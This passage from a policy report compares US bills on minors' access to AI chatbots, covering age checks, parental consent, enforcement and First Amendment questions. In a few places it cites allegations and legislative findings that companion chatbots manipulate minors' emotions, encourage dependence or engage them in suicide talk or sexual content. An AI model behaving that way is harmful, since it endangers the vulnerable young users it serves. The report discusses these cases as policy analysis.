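The markup also removed the right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC had endorsed the bill and still welcomed its approval. Markey's text would have let a parent or guardian sue a company for breaking the design or privacy rules and win both actual and punitive damages. Without that right, a family whose child's conversations had been used as training data would depend on the FTC or a state attorney general to enforce the bill. Those agencies choose their cases and are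 unlikely to bring one over a single child's chat history.

The two bills treat several features differently. The table compares the CHATBOT Act as introduced with Markey's text before the committee amended it.

| | CHATBOT Act | Youth AI Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and push notifications | Off by default; a parent with a family account can turn them on | Banned, except for notices that the user is talking to AI |
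| Advertising to minors | Allowed if it does not target them using their personal data | Banned |
| Memory | Most protective option by default; a parent with a family account can change it | Current session only; a parent can extend it to 30 days |
| Parent's access to conversations | Full record through a family account | No rule |

If both became law in these forms, companies would have to follow the stricter rule on each point. Cruz's bill would let a parent turn on notifications, but Markey's would still forbid the company to send them. Cruz's amendment on memory removes one such conflict by bringing Markey's bill closer to his own.

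### One parenting model

The CHATBOT Act has an unusually wide range of supporters, from the American Federation of Teachers to the America First Policy Institute, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The technology industry and one of its regular critics oppose the bill.

EFF's main objection is the title of a 2026 article by staff member Joe Mullin, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. In its letter to the committee, EFF argues that families disagree about how much independence a teenager should have, and that companies would have to build the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. Federal law does not require a 17-year-old to get permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and EFF sees no reason to require it for asking an AI assistant the same question.

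The bill leaves parents more choice than Mullin's title suggests. They could decline a family account for a teenager, or open one and change the settings. But they could not let a teenager open an account without formally consenting, and the family account would be compulsory for a child under 13. EFF is right that Congress would decide those two points for parents.

EFF also fears that the monitoring tools would create a permanent archive of intimate conversations, which hackers and lawyers would want. The April text requires parental access to a full record only in family accounts and does not require companies to keep it forever. Many chatbots already store a user's history, but a "full record" might have to include conversations that the teenager had deleted, in which case a company that now erases them would have to stop. EFF also argues that the safety-testing exception in Markey's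 bill would lead companies to collect more data from minors. This complaint is weaker, because the exception permits companies to use data for testing but does not require them to collect any.

EFF and CCIA agree that both bills would push companies toward checking everyone's age, despite the bills' disclaimers. A company that wrongly treats a 15-year-old as an adult risks a case over whether it should have known the user's age, and the easiest defense is to have checked. CCIA wants Congress to limit the test to actual knowledge. It also worries that regulators might infer knowledge from the general makeup of a service's audience, but the wording gives them little basis for that, since Markey's text refers to "a specific user" and the April CHATBOT text to "an individual".

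The CHATBOT Act would make companies delete a closed account's data immediately but also keep a copy available for 90 days, which CCIA identified as a contradiction. The April text makes the deletion duty subject to the 90-day rule, so this looks like clumsy drafting rather than an impossible demand. CCIA also wants lawmakers to concentrate on AI "designed and marketed" to foster lasting social or emotional relationships, a change that would matter far more. It would exclude search tools and office software, but probably also ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case.

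Parts of the CHATBOT Act have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. The Constitution does not protect obscenity, rules on targeted advertising are easier to defend than limits on what a teenager may read or ask, and the bill leaves many settings to parents rather than the government. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* nevertheless objects to locking services into their most restrictive settings. EFF criticizes Markey's design rules and points out that federal courts have largely blocked similar state laws.

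The consent rule for teenagers is probably the part most open to a constitutional challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and the majority doubted that a state could require a parent's consent before a child heard or said something. The Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in 2025, but that law concerned pornography. A chatbot that helps with history essays is much closer to the library book in EFF's comparison than to pornography.

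### The House package, toys and lawsuits

The House chose lighter rules. The chatbot provisions in the KIDS Act derive from the SAFE BOTs Act, introduced separately as H.R. 6489 on 5 December 2025, according to Bill Sponsor's *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025). A November 2025 draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) would require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI when a young user first interacts with it and again whenever the user asks, so a child who never asks might see the notice only once. The chatbot would also have to show crisis resources when the user raised suicide.

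The package's education measures come from the AWARE Act, which would have the FTC produce materials for parents, teachers and minors on using chatbots safely. The materials could help a parent who has never heard of Character.AI, but the measures don't require anything of the company that runs it.

The June compromise left room for stricter state laws, which matters a great deal because the federal rules are so light. California already requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to AI, and it could argue that this rule is stricter than a single notice. CCIA warns that under the similar approach in the Senate bills, every state would call its own requirements more protective and the courts would have to decide. CCIA has a point about the cost to companies, but the March version would have overridden state laws and given many children less protection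 than their states already provide.

The Senate's toy bill, S. 5171, would commission a National Academies study of the physical, mental, emotional and social risks of AI toys and have the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission write a joint action plan.

The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, relies on product liability instead of rules about accounts or settings. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue a developer if a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, harmed them. Companies would not have to check users' ages in advance, and a general-purpose chatbot would not be exempt because it lacked a romantic purpose. Families such as the Raines have already sued without such a law, but they have to persuade judges that existing liability law applies to chatbots. The bill would settle much of that question for future cases.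 Because a lawsuit comes after the injury, the bill would protect other children only if the prospect of damages made companies more careful.

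## How do the CHAT bills compare with the GUARD Act and KOSA?

Both CHAT Acts would let a 15-year-old use a companion chatbot under certain conditions. The GUARD Act would bar her from using one even if her parents approved. KOSA would let her use social media and online games with safeguards switched on, but it probably does not cover stand-alone chatbots.

### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) contains two texts, the original Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 and the replacement the Judiciary Committee reported on 11 May 2026. Accounts of the bill differ on the penalties because the maximum fine rose from $100,000 in the original to $250,000 in the replacement.

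The reported text would ban everyone under 18 from AI companions. Every user would need an account, and the company would have to verify that the user was an adult. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check. They would also have to repeat the check periodically. A company could accept a government identity document, or age information from a bank, phone or app store account if it originally came from such a document. It could also use any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether someone is an adult, but a typed-in birth date would not be enough. The company would have to encrypt the data, keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and never sell it.

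The committee narrowed the bill considerably. The October text required age checks for nearly all chatbots, so an adult would have needed to prove his age to use ChatGPT. It also counted as a companion any chatbot with human-like replies that was designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated emotional interaction. The reported text limits the checks to companions and defines them by their behavior. A chatbot is an AI companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also does at least one of the following:

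- persistently responds in ways that suggest affection or attachment
- engages in interactions involving "emotional disclosures from the user"
- presents a lasting persona and holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

Unlike the definitions in the CHAT Acts, this one has no "primary purpose" test, so a company could not avoid the ban by showing that most people use its product for something else.

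The bill's other rules would apply to all chatbots except those confined to a narrow subject. At the start of each conversation, every user would see a notice that the chatbot is AI. Users would also see a notice, repeated at reasonable intervals, that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. No chatbot could claim to be human or a licensed professional.

The bill would also create two federal crimes. A company would commit the first by offering the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them sexually explicit material. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Each carries a fine of up to $250,000 per offense, with no prison term. The October text was broader, covering chatbots that "encouraged"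 or "promoted" suicide to users of any age.

The US attorney general could separately seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the ban, the age checks or the notice rules. The bill's text lets state officials seek only injunctions, although EFF writes that they would enforce the fines too.

### KOSA in the Senate and the House

KOSA would regulate the design of online platforms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the version that the Commerce Committee approved in August would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features, so as to prevent and mitigate listed harms to minors. These harms include suicidal behavior, eating disorders, compulsive use, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs. The text as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), limits this duty to harms that a platform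 could reasonably foresee and to which the feature contributed. Its examples of such features include endless scrolling, notifications and rewards for time spent.

That text defines a minor as someone under 17. A platform that knew a user was a minor would have to offer limits on who could contact the minor, on location sharing and on features that encourage heavy use. The most protective settings would apply by default. Parents could see the settings and restrict time and purchases, but could change privacy settings only for a child under 13. The text expressly does not require platforms to disclose a minor's messages or searches, whereas the CHATBOT Act would give some parents a full record. KOSA also does not require age verification, although the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies might check ages anyway to ensure they comply.

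The amended bill covers online platforms, video games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors are likely to use. The introduced text defines an online platform as a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content". ChatGPT is not a forum, and it hardly fits the description of a messaging app, since the user is writing to software. Character.AI is closer to a forum because its users publish characters for others to talk to. But a court would have to find that the app is predominantly a forum, even though people mostly use it for private conversations.

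KOSA could cover a chatbot built into a social network, such as Meta's chatbot on Instagram, even if it doesn't cover ChatGPT. Instagram is clearly a covered platform, and a chatbot that keeps teenagers on it longer would probably count as a design feature.

The House version of KOSA, part of the KIDS Act, has no duty of care. It would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial deception. The list omits suicide and eating disorders. A platform that followed a sensible policy would have a good defense under the House bill even if one of its features kept harming users, whereas under the Senate bill the feature's design would itself be at issue. The House bill also covers only services with searchable profiles that other users can follow, which excludes most stand-alone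 chatbots.

KOSA's sponsors called the House bill a "pale imitation" of accountability in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. Cantwell made the more specific charge that the House bill would let social media companies get lawsuits against them thrown out, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill as passed, which the Congressional Research Service says leaves state contract, tort and product liability law in place.

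### The four bills side by side

The KOSA column describes the Senate version.

| | CHAT Act | CHAT Act 2.0 | GUARD Act | KOSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Chatbots whose primary purpose is companionship or emotional interaction | Similar, with more exclusions, plus educational chatbots | AI companions for the ban and age checks; nearly all chatbots for notices and crimes | Social media, online games, messaging apps and streaming |
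| Access for minors | With a parent's consent; none to sexually explicit chatbots | Allowed; therapeutic chatbots only under a licensed professional | No access to AI companions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Age check | Verification of every user | Stated age and birth date for new accounts | Verification of every companion user, repeated periodically | None required |
| Role of parents | Linked account, consent, suicide alerts | Contact details, controls, suicide alerts | None | Tools to view settings and limit time and purchases |
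| Disclosures | "Not human" notice to all users, at the start and every 60 minutes | "Not human" notice to minors, at the start and every 1 to 3 hours | AI and "no professional services" notices to all users | Notice to minors about safeguards and parental tools |
| Enforcement | FTC; state attorneys general, including for damages | FTC; state attorneys general, including for damages | US attorney general, with fines up to $250,000; states for injunctions only | FTC; state attorneys general |

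### One teenager, two products

If a 15-year-old girl signed up for a companion app, the first CHAT Act would require the app to verify her age, link her account to a parent's and wait for that parent's consent. If she later mentioned suicide, the app would have to tell the parent immediately.

Under CHAT Act 2.0, she would enter her birth date and a parent's contact details and could then start talking. The app would have to forget each conversation, remind her every hour that it is not human, and avoid acting as her boyfriend.

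The GUARD Act would require the app to block her. She might still be able to use it on an adult's phone, since the bill lets companies rely on age information from the phone's account. KOSA would probably have no effect unless the app also worked as a forum.

Suppose the same girl uses a general-purpose assistant for homework and tells it that she has no friends. Probably neither CHAT Act would apply, because companionship is not the assistant's primary purpose. If the company had built it primarily for education, CHAT Act 2.0 would apply, and any talk of suicide would trigger an alert to her parent.

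Under the GUARD Act, much would depend on the assistant's reply. If it sympathized and asked how she felt, it would be engaging in an interaction that involved an emotional disclosure. One warm conversation might be enough to make it a companion if the word "sustained" applies only to "interpersonal relationship", but if the word also applies to "emotional interaction", the assistant would probably have to reply this way over time. A cautious company might verify everyone's age or make the assistant answer such remarks coolly. Cool replies might prevent an unhealthy attachment, but they could also discourage a lonely girl from saying more.

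The GUARD Act's criminal provisions would apply to the assistant in any case. They are the part of the bill most relevant to Matthew Raine's allegations about ChatGPT, though a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. KOSA would cover the assistant only if it was part of a covered platform.

The CHATBOT Act would treat both products alike and require a parent's consent before she could open an account with either.

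### A ban or a parent's consent

The best argument for a ban is that a parent's permission does not make a dangerous product safe. The GUARD Act's findings describe companions that manipulate emotions and exploit the "developmental vulnerabilities of minors". Shops may not sell cigarettes to a 15-year-old, even with a parent's permission. Parents would also have to decide whether to consent before their child had formed any attachment to the chatbot, with little idea how the conversations would develop. And a ban does not depend on parents reading their children's conversations or receiving alerts about them.

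The best argument against a blanket ban is that teenagers and families differ, and parents know their children better than Congress does. EFF gives the examples of an isolated teenager who practices social interaction with a chatbot and a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child. ITIF opposes blanket bans for similar reasons and prefers parental controls that each family can adjust. Senator Husted's office introduced CHAT Act 2.0 with the slogan that children need protection online "the same way we do in the physical world". That comparison supports either parental choice or a ban, since parents may take a child to an R-rated film but cannot let a shop sell her cigarettes.

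The evidence is too weak to justify banning AI companions for all minors, since the worst cases do not show how often companions harm the teenagers who use them. A ban could also push some teenagers toward general-purpose assistants or foreign apps that ignore American law. A ban is easier to justify for 13-year-olds than for 17-year-olds, and for simulated romance than for practicing conversation, but the GUARD Act makes neither distinction. CHAT Act 2.0 is at least meant to make companions safer by banning simulated romance and most memory, though it does little to secure a parent's consent.

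### Objections to checking everyone's age

A ban for minors requires adults to prove they are adults. EFF acknowledges that the committee fixed some of the GUARD Act's broadest problems but still opposes the bill. EFF argues that millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank, and that others will give up a lawful service rather than hand over sensitive data. It also fears that $250,000 fines will lead small developers to block young users from products the bill was never meant to cover.

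The reported text addresses some of this by allowing more methods than the October version. Its clause on other commercially reasonable methods might allow a face scan that estimates age without recording a name. The data rules would reduce the damage from a leak, but an adult who had to show a passport before discussing his divorce with a chatbot would still not be anonymous.

EFF also warns that a customer service chatbot could count as a companion if it responds sympathetically to an angry customer. The exclusion for narrow chatbots should prevent that in most cases, but it applies only if the chatbot is "unable" to discuss other topics. A company that built its service on a general language model might struggle to guarantee that.

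ITIF would replace age checks with a "child flag". Parents would mark a device as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age. The GUARD Act also allows companies to use age information from a phone's operating system, but it keeps out users without proof of adulthood, while ITIF's system would admit anyone without a flag. The flag would protect privacy much better than age checks, but it would do little for a teenager whose parents never set it.

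### What the Supreme Court has and has not settled

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may check ages to keep it from them. Because the majority considered the burden on adults incidental, it applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than the strict scrutiny that usually defeats laws restricting speech based on its content.

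Cruz cited the ruling in support of the SCREEN Act, which covers pornography sites, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The ruling supports the chatbot bills less directly. It establishes that age verification is not unconstitutional in itself, and Congress could probably require age checks for an app built around sexual role-play. But most conversations with a companion are not obscene, even for a 15-year-old, and the GUARD Act would bar her from a companion that discussed only school and loneliness.

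For that kind of speech, the Court's 2011 decision on violent video games is the closer precedent. The justices refused to let California create a new category of speech that was unlawful only for children, and they found the state's research on harm inadequate. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. The GUARD Act includes a finding that such an interest exists, and the committee added a clause to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. The government would still need evidence to support that finding, and it would have difficulty showing that a complete ban is narrowly tailored when CHAT Act 2.0 offers a less restrictive alternative.

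All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. In May 2025, the federal trial judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. That ruling does not bind other courts. Minors who use chatbots have constitutional rights, and a ban restricts what they may read, even though a chatbot has no such rights and its developer may not have intended any particular sentence. Courts will probably give minors' interest in reading the output some protection, even if they treat the chatbot as a product when it injures someone.

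Some speech has no First Amendment protection, whoever produces it. The committee moved the GUARD Act's crimes closer to that category by using "solicits, induces, or coerces" instead of "encourages, promotes", which would be harder to defend in court. In 2014, Minnesota's supreme court struck down a state ban on encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. CHAT Act 2.0 may be more open to a First Amendment challenge because it would require companies to prevent chatbots from "encouraging or normalizing" suicide.

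### KOSA and the power to define harm

KOSA's sponsors say its duty of care regulates products, not speech. They describe its targets as "online predators, addictive algorithms, and harmful product design" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. A recent case gives them some support. According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, the court held that a platform may be liable for a harmful design feature even if the feature also affects how people communicate, and the jury found that the platforms had not taken reasonable care. However, the case was a lawsuit over injuries and did not test a law that lists harms in advance.

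Critics think rules on design will end up regulating content too. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA lets the government define protected content as dangerous to minors. Roll Call reported that NetChoice raised a similar objection to the House bill but otherwise considered it an improvement. The problem would be worse if KOSA covered chatbots. A company can switch off notifications without changing what a chatbot tells a user, but an affectionate tone is both a design choice and part of the message.

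Sen. Edward Markey is concerned about who would enforce KOSA. After the August markup, he warned in a statement from his office (2026) that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people, and accused the Trump administration's FTC of already targeting transgender children. An official who opposes videos about changing gender might argue, for example, that a platform harmed teenagers' mental health by recommending them.

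The Senate text as introduced partly addresses this concern. It bars the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of users' viewpoints, and it does not require platforms to stop minors from searching for content. A platform could use the first rule to defend itself in court, but it might instead stop recommending the videos to avoid an investigation. A gay 15-year-old who did not know what to search for would then never see them. Markey did not call for the bill's defeat, and he offered to keep working with its sponsors.
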